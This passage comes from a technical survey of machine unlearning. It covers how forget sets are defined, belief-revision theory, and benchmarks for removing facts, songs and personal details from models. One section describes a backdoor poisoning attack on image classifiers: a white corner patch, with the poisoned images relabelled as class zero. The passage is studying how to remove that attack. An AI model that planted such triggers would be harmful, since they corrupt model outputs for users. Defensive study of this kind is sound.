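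It is hard to say where derived capabilities begin. The recipe for a particular toxin may appear in a limited number of documents, so its S_full is reasonably clear. Skill at finding security flaws in software probably draws on ordinary programming text as well, and a model retrained without all of that text would be a poor programmer. Triantafillou and colleagues count the removal of dangerous knowledge and capabilities as concept removal. They also note that researchers usually start from a finished model without knowing which training examples produced a behaviour, and that the forget set may contain text the model never trained on. Neither definition, as written, covers such text, since both assume the forget set comes from the training data.

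### When developers find only some of the corrupted data

Researchers can know S_full exactly in an experiment if they plant the behaviour themselves. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach with image classifiers. It covers the case where a developer discovers that someone has corrupted the training data but can identify only some of the corrupted examples.

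Goel and colleagues corrupted training data in two ways. In the poisoning attack, they turned a patch in the bottom right of some training images white, covering 0.3% of the pixels, and relabelled those images as class zero so that the model would learn to answer "class zero" whenever it saw the patch. In the second attack, they took two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and gave half the images in each the other class's label. The attacks corrupted 1% of the training data, or 10% for cats and dogs. Each unlearning algorithm then received a random sample of between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images as its forget set. They measured accuracy on new images of the affected kind, and separately on all other images.

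Retraining without the forget set gives the best available result when the set contains every corrupted image, but it failed to remove the harm when the set contained 80% of them. CIFAR-10, one of the image collections, has 50,000 training images. Poisoning 1% of them means altering 500, and a developer who finds 80% of those leaves 100 in place. Retraining is perfect untraining, so it reproduces A(D∖S) exactly, but it fails here because the developer needs A(D∖S_full). *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes the same setting and also says that naive retraining is not the gold standard there.

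One algorithm, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did remove the effect of the white patch when given only 10% of the poisoned images. It weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set relative to the other data. However, it also significantly reduced overall accuracy, and it failed completely on the mislabelled classes. A likely reason for the difference is that every poisoned image contains the same patch, whereas a mislabelled cat looks like any other cat. Triantafillou and colleagues point to later work by Schoepf and colleagues on how the regularity of a corruption affects an algorithm's ability to remove all of it.

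Goel and colleagues describe unlearning for privacy as a computational problem, since retraining would solve it if it didn't take so much compute. When a developer knows only part of S_full, there is also a statistical problem, because they must infer the rest of the group from a sample. Goel and colleagues cite results in learning theory which suggest that using the known corrupted images to find the others may be impossible when the sample is small and the corruption is well hidden.

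Unlearning corrupted data is easier to test than most requests to forget, because the correct output is known. A picture of a ship with a white patch in the corner is still a picture of a ship, so the corrected model should label it as one. There is no comparable correct answer for a model asked about Stephen King after forgetting him.

### A distribution to leave and a distribution to keep

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, define the goal without reference to S_full. They start from two distributions, p₁ for the material to forget and p₂ for the material to preserve. Developers must delete examples until the distribution p of the remaining data satisfies two conditions:

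KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α

KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p), measures how badly the distribution p describes data from q. It is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over examples x from q, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The first condition therefore moves the data away from the unwanted material, and the second limits the damage to the rest.

For example, if p₁, p₂ and p are all normal distributions with variance 1, the divergence between any two is half the squared distance between their centres. If p₁ is centred at 0 and p₂ at 2, choosing p = p₂ gives a removal of 2 with no damage. Raising the removal to 4.5 requires moving p to 3, past p₂, which worsens preservation by 0.5. With α = 2 and ε = 0.5, every centre from 2 to 3 is acceptable.

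This definition therefore accepts a range of results, though its tolerances make that range explicit. It also sets no upper limit on removal, so only the preservation condition limits how much is removed. The (ε, δ) definition of unlearning rules out forgetting more than a retrained model would, but under this definition a distribution at 3 counts as further removed than one that simply leaves out the unwanted material.

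Allouah and colleagues also measured how much of an unwanted group developers must delete before a newly trained model shows any effect. In one experiment, the group was all the comments in a toxicity data set that contained any of five common profanities, about 8.6% of the total. They deleted a growing share of these comments, retrained a simple classifier each time, and measured its recall, the share of toxic comments in the profane group that it still caught. Recall stayed near 0.88 until they had deleted about 80% of the group. With random deletion, recall fell to around 0.7 only after they had deleted 95%. In another experiment, they had to delete 80% of the cat pictures at random to halve a classifier's accuracy on cats, but only 50% when they started with the pictures most distinctive of cats.

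The experiments used small classifiers, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. The results still agree with Goel and colleagues' finding that examples left out of the forget set can preserve a concept in the model. They also show that a smaller forget set can work as well as a larger one, since a well-chosen half of S_full had as much effect as a random 80%.

The method requires samples from both groups at the start, so a developer can use it to choose which known examples to delete first, but not to find unknown ones. Meeting the conditions on the data also may not change how a model behaves. Allouah and colleagues prove that the best model for the edited data has an excess loss on p₁ of at least α − δ₁, where δ₁ is the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs alone. Suppose that the edited data contain far fewer questions about a certain novelist than p₁ does,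 but give the same answers to those that remain. The divergence then comes entirely from the inputs, so the guaranteed excess loss is zero.

### Where is the text of a song?

A request to stop a model from reciting a song looks more concrete than a request to make it forget horror fiction, because the song has a definite text. Jha and colleagues built the CleanSlate benchmark to test the step from such a request to a forget set. It contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025, and 50 books. The task is to stop a model from reciting about 50 of these works while keeping it able to recite the others. The model should also retain factual knowledge of all the works, which CleanSlate tests with 12,088 questions, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

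The training text that supports a recitation is spread widely. Jha and colleagues searched a corpus from a late stage of language-model training for runs of at least five words that exactly matched a work. They found matches for 98.6% of the works, with a median of 119 documents per work and a maximum of 45,338. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and exact matches of at least 50 words in a January 2025 web crawl already covered the whole song. A change in punctuation or capital letters breaks a match, so these counts miss some overlap. They also don't establish that any particular document taught the model the words.

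A model can sometimes recite a text without having trained on a copy of it. Two models gave a high probability to parts of the chorus of The Weeknd's song "Drive", which came out in 2025, after they were trained. The chorus is so repetitive that the rest can almost be predicted from its opening. If S_full means every copy of the song in the training data, it is empty for these models, and retraining without it would change nothing. Jha and colleagues also cite a finding by Ken Liu and co-authors that language models can complete a text word for word even when the training data contain no exact match for it.

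Jha and colleagues built forget sets in three ways. For the first, BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, retrieved 100 segments of text for each work. For the second, Infini-gram found the longest exact matches. The third, which they call evaluation-aware, was made from the test's own passages. Nobody handling a real request would know the test in advance, but this set shows what happens when retrieval is not an obstacle. The table gives average results for six models after unlearning with SimNPO. The second and third columns show the fall in the number of extractable passages, and the last two show changes in accuracy in percentage points.

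| Forget set | Requested works | Works to keep | Questions about works | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining mix | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, late-stage mix | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Infini-gram, late-stage mix | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Evaluation-aware | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

With retrieved text, the models on average lost slightly more of the works they were meant to keep than of the works they were meant to forget, but results varied widely between models. With BM25 and the pretraining mix, OLMo-3-32B lost 43.1% of the passages it was meant to forget and 30.8% of the others, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 28.9% and 51.2%. Two of the smaller models hardly changed.

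The evaluation-aware sets worked much better on the requested works, but part of the difference may come from their size. For OLMo-3-32B, the evaluation-aware set had 67,323 passages and the BM25 set had 2,737. Jha and colleagues kept the number of passes over the data fixed, so the model trained on about 25 times as many examples with the larger set. Retrieved text can also be sufficient, since UNDIAL suppressed nearly all the requested passages with the BM25 sets in the three-model comparison.

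The damage to other works is harder to explain by a bad choice of text, because the evaluation-aware set contains exactly the passages at issue. Jha and colleagues attribute it to overlap, arguing that the text supporting one work also supports many others. The retain set may also have contributed, because it consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages and so did not require the algorithm to preserve the recitation of any other song. The passages from fifty songs and books are also examples of reciting memorised text in general, so an algorithm could satisfy the forgetting part of the objective by suppressing all recitation. Without a retrained model for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the 86.3% loss is excessive, although it seems unlikely that leaving 50 works out of training would make a model forget most of the passages it knew from thousands of others.

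The size of the request also matters, but its effect differs between unlearning methods. With evaluation-aware sets, increasing the request from 50 works to 100 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average loss of general ability from 10.4 points to 1.5 under SimNPO, but increased it from 15.6 points to 29.5 under RMU.

### Forget sets that miss what the model knows

Someone who asks a company to remove their personal details from a model can't see which details the model has learned, so the request may omit some that it has learned or include some that it hasn't. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both errors in *Confess What You Know*.

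Kim and colleagues chose 20 targets from TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. They divided 15 question-answer pairs for each target into three groups of five. The model had learned the first two groups, but the unlearning request included the first and left out the second. The model had never seen the third group, which one version of the request included. The researchers then applied gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set. The table shows the average probability that the model gave to correct answers before unlearning and after 60 steps.

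| Answers the model had learned | Before | Request with learned facts only | Request with unlearned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested facts | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Omitted facts about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Under the first request, the model's score fell by 0.37 on the omitted facts about the targets and by 0.34 on facts about unrelated authors. Nearly all of the loss on the omitted facts was therefore general damage to the model. Unlearning five facts about an author caused almost no further forgetting specific to that author.

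Kim and colleagues explain this with a first-order approximation. If g_F is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, g_E the gradient on some other set E, and η the step size, one step of gradient ascent changes the loss on E by about

ΔL(E) ≈ η · ⟨g_F, g_E⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and summing the products. A large positive value means that forgetting F also damages E. The value for omitted facts about the same authors was close to the value for facts about other authors, so the update affected both kinds of fact about equally.

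Expanding the forget set with facts that the model had never learned barely improved forgetting of the requested facts, but it reduced the probability of correct answers about other authors from 0.658 to 0.412. Under untraining, a fact the model never trained on requires no change. Gradient ascent changes the weights anyway, and Kim and colleagues found that the gradients for the never-learned facts overlapped with those for the retained facts far more than the gradients for the learned facts did. Gradient ascent is a crude method, so other algorithms might do less damage.

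To address this, Kim and colleagues prompt the model for everything it can state about a person, ask follow-up questions, discard answers that vary between attempts, and use the rest as the forget set. This changes the target, because the forget set now depends on the model's output instead of its training data. They accept that the set will include a false statement if the model repeats it consistently, and that it doesn't show which document the model learned a fact from.

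Errors in a forget set's wording seem to matter much less than errors in its coverage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, tried to remove hazardous knowledge from the language model Zephyr-7B using degraded versions of the WMDP texts. They masked random tokens, had the model paraphrase the texts, or produced paraphrases with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. Two algorithms, NPO and RMU, lowered the model's scores on questions about this knowledge about as much with these versions as with the originals. Masking noticeably weakened the effect only when it covered more than about 30% of the tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the words carrying most of the meaning usually survive such changes.

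This result is hard to describe as untraining. The model had probably never trained on the paraphrases, so removing their influence would have meant leaving the model unchanged. The paraphrases worked because the algorithms used them as samples of a subject. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues' finding about omitted facts, because a paraphrase still contains the original information. The experiments also used different algorithms, and a score for a whole field of knowledge can fall even if the model retains many individual facts.

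### The available scope and the ideal scope

A forget set could also stand for every way of expressing the same information. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "real" forget set, which consists of texts in the training corpus, from an "ideal" one, which adds equivalent texts that the corpus does not contain. The paper defines both for a single statement, such as "Ron is 16 years old", and for a whole domain, such as Harry Potter. For domains, it uses a function that assigns each text to a domain, so the real forget set for Harry Potter is every training text the function assigns to it.

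The ideal set is useful for training and testing because a model that no longer completes one sentence may still answer a rephrased question. However, it does not define a new reference model. The added texts are by definition outside the corpus, so retraining without the ideal set is the same as retraining without the real set. Xu and colleagues keep retraining without the real set as the most feasible gold standard.

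Their definition for single statements also has a gap if taken literally. The real set contains only exact copies of the statement, so if the corpus also has the sentence "Ron, who is sixteen, …", the real set excludes it. It cannot be one of the additions either, because it is already in the corpus. A model retrained without the forget set would still learn Ron's age from that sentence.

No one has an ideal forget set to compare with, so Xu and colleagues judge their synthetic forget sets indirectly. They have the target model generate the texts, then measure how varied the texts are and how close they lie to the domain's name in a numerical representation of meaning. Their Harry Potter set scored better than earlier ones on both measures with half as much text. These scores are evidence that the texts concern Harry Potter and cover it broadly, but whether a review of one of the films belongs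 in the set depends on φ, which someone has to choose.

The gap for single statements would close if the real set included every text in the corpus with the same meaning as the request, but someone would then have to decide what counts as the same meaning. Xu and colleagues include logical entailments as well as paraphrases, so a request to forget that Ron is 16 could also cover the fact that he is a teenager.

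## If one fact must be forgotten, which related facts go with it?

Facts that imply the target cause more difficulty than facts the target implies. Suppose a model must forget that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. It can still infer this if it retains both the fact that the tower is in Paris and the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The model must lose at least one of these two facts, but logic alone does not determine which.

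### How to give up a belief

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the same choice in people's beliefs and in databases. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, developed the standard theory, known as AGM after their initials. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows logically from its members. Contraction removes a sentence a from K, along with any others that must go with it, and leaves the set K ÷ a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives six basic postulates for contraction. In the table, Cn(X) is everything that follows from X, and X + a is everything that follows from X and a together.

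| Postulate | Formal condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ a = Cn(K ÷ a) | What remains includes all its own consequences |
| Success | a ∉ K ÷ a, unless a is a logical truth | The unwanted sentence is gone |
| Inclusion | K ÷ a ⊆ K | Nothing new appears |
| Vacuity | If a ∉ K, then K ÷ a = K | Giving up something not believed changes nothing |
| Extensionality | If a and b are logically equivalent, K ÷ a = K ÷ b | Wording makes no difference |
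| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ a) + a | Adding the sentence back restores every original belief |

A person who no longer believes that the tower is in the capital could give up the tower's location, Paris's status as the capital, or both. Each option can satisfy all six postulates because of how AGM builds a contraction. It starts from the remainders, which are the largest subsets of K that do not imply a. Some remainders contain the tower's location and others contain the fact about the capital, but none contains both. A selection function picks one or more remainders, and the contraction keeps only what they have in common. The theory's central theorem is that an operation satisfies the six postulates exactly when some selection function produces it. The postulates therefore limit the options but do not determine which one to take.

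AGM requires a ranking of beliefs to determine which ones to give up. Gärdenfors proposed epistemic entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how useful they are for inquiry and deliberation, so a law of nature normally outranks a single observation. When a belief a is removed, another belief b survives if "a or b" ranks strictly above a. Suppose someone believes that the tower is in the capital only because they believe that it is in Paris and that Paris is the capital, and they rank the first of these premises below the second. The conclusion then ranks no higher than "the tower is in Paris". "The tower is in the capital, or Paris is the capital" ranks at least as high as "Paris is the capital", and so above the conclusion. Removing the conclusion therefore leaves the belief that Paris is the capital and removes the belief that the tower is in Paris.

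Ranking facts by how useful they are for inquiry may be wrong for a request to forget. A person who wants a medical diagnosis deleted might prefer to lose the most informative supporting fact, because it is also the most revealing. AGM can use a different ranking, but someone has to supply it.

Recovery is the most disputed postulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. If a reliable source later reports that she did have a child, Recovery requires the reader to believe again in both the son and the daughter, although the source mentioned neither. This would be a serious defect in unlearning, because even if a model had given up both premises about the Eiffel Tower, a user could restore them by telling it that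 the tower is in the capital.

### Where a language model differs from a set of beliefs

AGM treats each sentence as either believed or not believed, whereas a language model assigns probabilities. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to the tower being in Paris and 0.95 to Paris being the capital. The rules of probability then require at least 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85 for the conclusion that the tower is in the capital. If that conclusion must fall to 0.10, the two premises' probabilities can add up to at most 1.10. Infinitely many pairs qualify, including (0.15, 0.95), (0.55, 0.55) and (0.90, 0.20), so the choice is no longer just which of the two premises to give up.

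A language model's outputs need not follow these rules. After unlearning, the model might assign 0.10 to the conclusion and still assign 0.90 and 0.95 to the premises. It might also answer the same question differently when the question is reworded. Classical logic handles such conflicts badly because every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the only inconsistent belief set is the one that contains every sentence in the language.

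Some logicians avoid this problem by working with a belief base, a list of the beliefs a person holds independently, leaving out those that merely follow from them. In one example from the encyclopedia, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Both therefore expect her to vote for it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Two language models could also give the same answers before unlearning and different answers after it, and a developer can't tell from the matching answers which facts each model holds independently.

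*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) discusses a related problem for methods that change a fact in a trained model instead of removing it. It compares edited models with an ideal Bayesian agent, which revises its probabilities consistently as evidence arrives, and identifies 12 open problems. Some concern whether language models have editable beliefs, and whether they resemble rational agents, simulators of agents, or databases. The answers affect what a correct deletion would be, because a database row can be deleted without changing the others, while a rational agent that rejects a conclusion can't keep accepting all the premises that entail it.

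### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, introduced a stricter goal in which the target must not follow from anything the model still knows. They represent the model's knowledge as a set of facts, K, and a set of rules, R. One rule says that if X's husband is Z, and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. From "Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross" and "Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross", it follows that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If an algorithm removes the facts U, it has deeply unlearned the target fact k when

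k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

Here Ω(K∖U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that the rules allow someone to deduce from them.

Wu and colleagues prefer minimal solutions, in which restoring any of the removed facts would make the target deducible again. If the three facts about the Ross family are all the model knows, there are two minimal solutions. Both remove the target, but one also removes the fact about Camila's marriage, while the other removes the fact about Wyatt's father. The facts left in each case correspond to a remainder in AGM, and Wu and colleagues accept either solution. For more than half the facts in their data set, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal solutions.

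They score an algorithm against whichever minimal solution U* it comes closest to:

Recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U*| / |U*| over all minimal solutions U*

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that solution that the model keeps. In the Ross example, an algorithm that removes only the target gets a recall of ½, although anyone who knows the other two facts can still deduce the target. In general, a recall below 1 means the target remains deducible, because any set of removed facts that blocks every deduction contains a complete minimal solution.

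To test this, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules about families. They trained four language models on the facts, then tried to remove 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. No algorithm averaged at least 0.8 on both recall and accuracy for any model. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b had the best accuracy, keeping 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 0.8. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, but deep unlearning of a single fact sometimes required removing more than ten. Since a recall of 0.8 still leaves the target deducible, complete deep unlearning would probably have lowered accuracy further.

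Deep unlearning can also require more than retraining would achieve. Suppose one document says Camila is Wyatt's mother, another names her husband, and a third names the same man as Wyatt's father. A model retrained without the first document may still learn the other two facts and infer that Camila is Wyatt's mother. That inference is correct behaviour under the definition based on retraining, but a failure of deep unlearning. Retraining without one of the other two documents as well would provide a reference model for deep unlearning, but someone would have to choose which one to omit.

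The definition also depends on the rules. Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, so the rule about husbands and fathers is a good guess but not a logical certainty. In a similar example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano could infer it from the crater at its summit and the fact that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites form craters too, so the conclusion is likely but not certain. Someone must decide how strong an inference has to be before its premises count as a leak.

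### Which link to cut?

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use the model's confidence to decide both how strong an inference must be and which premise to remove. They search for supporting paths, which are chains of facts that another model judges sufficient to infer the target. A path's confidence is the model's lowest confidence in any fact on it. Deep unlearning succeeds if the model's confidence in the target and in each path considered is at or below a chosen threshold. This measure ignores length, so a chain of five facts, each at 0.80, scores the same as a chain of two, although the chance that all five are true would be only about 0.33 if they were independent.

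To decide which facts to forget, they look for the cheapest set that breaks every path, where the cost of losing a fact is the model's confidence in it. For example, the model might infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from either of their parents. Suppose its confidence in each parental link is as follows:

| Parent | Link to Ron | Link to Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Molly | 0.90 | 0.85 |

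The set must include one link from each row. The set with the lowest total confidence, 1.65, consists of the facts that Arthur and Molly are Ginny's parents. If the model's confidence in Molly's link to Ginny were 0.91 instead of 0.85, the lowest set would instead be that Arthur is Ginny's father and Molly is Ron's mother. A small change in confidence can therefore change which facts the model should forget, and this instability makes an objective ill-posed in Hadamard's sense.

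The procedure uses the model's confidence to rank facts by entrenchment, so it removes the facts the model is least confident in. This settles which facts go, but confidence is a poor measure of how much anyone needs a fact. The procedure would remove a little-known medical warning before a famous piece of film trivia.

Wang, Niu and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 facts from Harry Potter. They compared forgetting the targets alone, with every supporting fact found, and with the minimum cut. The table shows results for one algorithm, NPO. "Paths broken" is a score that reaches 1 when every path contains at least one fact that the model gets wrong or has no confidence in. "Nearby answers" is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

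| Facts to forget | Qwen3.5-27B: paths broken | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers | Gemma4-31B: paths broken | Gemma4-31B: nearby answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.568 | 0.897 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and cheapest cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.900 |

Gemma's perfect score comes from a broken model that also scored zero on a reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this collapse but left many of Gemma's paths intact. Forgetting only the targets broke a surprisingly large share of the paths in both models, perhaps because some targets supported others or because the algorithm damaged related facts. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, Qwen scored −0.168 when only the targets were forgotten, meaning that its confidence in the supporting paths increased on average.

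The result also depends on whether the search finds the paths. It found usable paths for 93% of Gemma's targets and 96% of Qwen's, but kept only 1,376 paths for Gemma, compared with 2,794 from a reference graph of the books. When Wang, Niu and colleagues increased the number of targets from 50 to 200 on Qwen, the average score for broken paths across five algorithms fell from 0.99 to 0.73. They suggest the search may have covered the additional targets less well.

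### Testing the boundary from both sides

A developer can also define the boundary by example, listing questions the model should no longer answer and nearby questions it should still answer. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* with SUITE, a collection of training and test questions on four topics: the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts to forget.

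A direct question about the disaster is "How many seconds after lift-off did *Challenger* break apart?" The reverse question is "Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off?" An indirect question, such as "How long into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?", leaves out the shuttle's name. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no variant gets the model to reveal it. The indirect questions appear only in the test, so an algorithm cannot train on them.

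These indirect questions differ from the deductions in deep unlearning because the model works out that the question is about *Challenger* and then recalls the target itself. SUITE's questions therefore don't systematically test whether the model could calculate the 73 seconds from the times of lift-off and break-up.

SUITE also has 16 tiers of facts that the model should keep, ordered by their distance from the topic. The closest tier includes the year of *Challenger*'s first flight, and later tiers move through similar disasters to more distant subjects. Other questions share only wording with the forgotten facts, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres, or the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench.

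Peleg and colleagues compared training on all of these kinds of question with training on a narrower set of only direct questions to forget and related facts to keep. The table gives results for the *Challenger* topic on a small Llama model. "Revealed" is the percentage of facts the model gave away in at least one answer, and "kept" is its average accuracy on facts it should retain.

| Algorithm | Narrow training: revealed | Narrow training: kept | Full training: revealed | Full training: kept |
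|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 45.2 |
| JensUn | 12 | 45.7 | 0 | 49.1 |
| NPO | 96 | 40.8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 39.5 | 36 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 47.1 | 0 | 50.5 |

After narrow training with RMU, the model revealed only 4% of the facts in answer to direct questions, but 80% once indirect questions were included and 100% in answer to reverse questions. This violates something like AGM's Extensionality, since whether a fact was forgotten depended on the wording of the question. Full training improved forgetting for every algorithm except RMU, and improved retention for every algorithm except NPO. Peleg and colleagues' JensUn++ came closest to the original model's accuracy on the facts to keep, but it still lost accuracy near the boundary. When the small Llama model had to forget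 all four topics in turn, its average accuracy on the closest tier fell from 44.0% to 38.7%.

Peleg and colleagues conclude that unlearning is "ill-defined" without a fine-grained boundary between what to forget and what to keep. Their results support this, because the same algorithms behaved very differently once the training questions marked the boundary more precisely. But more than one detailed boundary can be reasonable. Peleg and colleagues had a language model generate the tiers and then checked them by hand, and another team might decide that forgetting the disaster includes forgetting an astronaut's earlier career. SUITE measures how well a model follows the boundary Peleg and colleagues chose, which may differ from the one a requester wants.

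### The same links can protect a fact or expose it

The more connected a fact is, the harder it might seem to remove, since the model has more ways to reach it. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that the direction of this relationship depends on the unlearning algorithm. They built networks of names that occur together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles about US senators, then gave each question an entanglement score:

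Score = sum over the named entities of (number of mentions) × 0.85^(distance to the nearest central figure)

Distance is the number of links in the network. A question that mentions Harry once and a minor character two links from the nearest central figure scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

Before unlearning, models answered questions with higher scores correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Shah and colleagues then tried two algorithms. WHP trains the model to give generic continuations, and GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers. The correlations remained positive after WHP, between 0.16 and 0.33, but became negative after GA+KL, between −0.14 and −0.25, in all eight combinations of subject and model. Shah and colleagues think the likely explanation is that connected facts share weights, so gradient ascent on one fact repeatedly damages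 the others.

Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to change the score while keeping the meaning. Raising low scores increased correct answers after WHP from 11% to 69%, but reduced them after GA+KL from 13% to 4%. Lowering high scores had the opposite effects. They interpret this as evidence that entanglement causes the difference. However, the score describes the question rather than the fact, and raising it means naming more people or things in the question. Those names can themselves be useful clues, which might explain why the rewriting had such a large effect when the correlations were modest.

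Another of their results is hard to reconcile with a simple reversal. Questions that appealed to authority, such as one addressed to "a Hogwarts records official", had the highest average entanglement scores. They produced more correct answers than plain questions in all eight combinations, by 5 to 17 percentage points, but should have produced fewer if entanglement made correct answers less likely after GA+KL. The reversal appeared within each style of question but not between styles, so wording affects recall in ways that the score doesn't capture.

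### What kind of thing did the user ask to forget?

Which related facts should be forgotten also depends on the type of request. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six types in BEMULA, a benchmark for AI agents that store information from earlier conversations in an external memory. For these agents, forgetting means changing that memory, not the model's weights. The examples below are invented to illustrate the paper's six types.

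| Type of request | Example | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | My street address | Whether the name of my nearest station may stay |
| Combination of facts | My employer and my salary | Whether related facts, such as my job title, may stay |
| Category | Everything medical | Whether a gym membership counts as medical |
| Unstated inference | That I have kidney disease | Which supporting facts must go |
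| Time period | Everything from March | Whether a fact repeated in June may stay |
| Replacement | My new phone number instead of the old one | Whether the old number must disappear |

BEMULA contains 135 requests to forget in 50 simulated dialogues. Each dialogue also has a version without the requests, because a system that never stored a fact would otherwise seem to have forgotten it. To pass, a system must stop revealing the target, resist attempts to extract it and keep unrelated facts. For most types of request, it must also still be able to learn similar facts. No system passed more than 1.5% of requests, and most passed none.

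Requests to forget a category or a time period were the hardest, since the system must find many separate entries and identify which ones belong. Replacement looked much easier. With the two stronger language models, every memory system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the memory systems often added the new value without removing the old one, whereas replacing a belief in AGM means first removing whatever contradicts the new one. Under attack, no system protected the old value more than 30.5% of the time.

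The Eiffel Tower problem also arises when a user asks an assistant to forget something it was never told but could infer. Suppose a user has told an assistant that they visit a certain clinic every Tuesday, and separately that the clinic treats only kidney patients. If the user asks it to forget that they have kidney disease, deleting either fact blocks the inference, but deleting the Tuesday visits also stops the assistant from reminding them of their appointments. Xie and colleagues test only whether the system has forgotten the conclusion, not whether it keeps the source facts. Under this test, an assistant that deletes both facts can do as well as one that deletes only the fact about the clinic's patients, even though the user would probably prefer to keep the reminders.

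## What do the common forgetting losses optimise?

Once developers have decided which facts a model should lose, they need a loss to train it with. Most methods use the general objective given earlier, without its distance penalty:

J(θ) = L_f(θ) + λ · L_r(θ)

L_f is the forget loss, L_r is the retain loss, and λ (lambda) is a weight of zero or more. Raising λ protects the retained material but weakens forgetting.

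*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes two common retain losses. One is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which is low when the model predicts that text well. The other is the KL divergence between the changed model's predictions on the retain set and the original model's. Because the original model trained on the forget set, the second loss preserves any influence that the forget set had on those predictions.

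Developers have to choose λ themselves, because a request to forget something doesn't specify it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, varied λ from 0 to 5 while removing 10% of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. General performance rose throughout, but resemblance to a retrained model peaked when λ was about 2. They set λ to 5 to remove half the authors and to 12 to remove 90%. They could recognise a good value because TOFU is small enough for researchers to retrain the model and compare. Developers who can't retrain need another rule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, chose settings by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a retention score, which treats the two as equally important.

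### Lowering the probability of the answer

The formula for gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the training loss, is

L_GA(θ) = average of log p_θ(y | x) over the forget set

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer to forget, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the changed model gives to y after x. Logarithms are natural throughout. The gradient ascent loss, log p_θ(y | x), is −0.11 when the probability is 0.90, −0.51 at 0.60, −4.6 at 0.01 and −13.8 at one in a million. It falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the objective has no minimum and fails Hadamard's first condition, that a solution exists.

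This loss also pushes harder on an answer as the model becomes less likely to give it. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a one-token answer with probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p, which is 0.10 when p is 0.90, 0.40 when p is 0.60 and 0.99 when p is 0.01.

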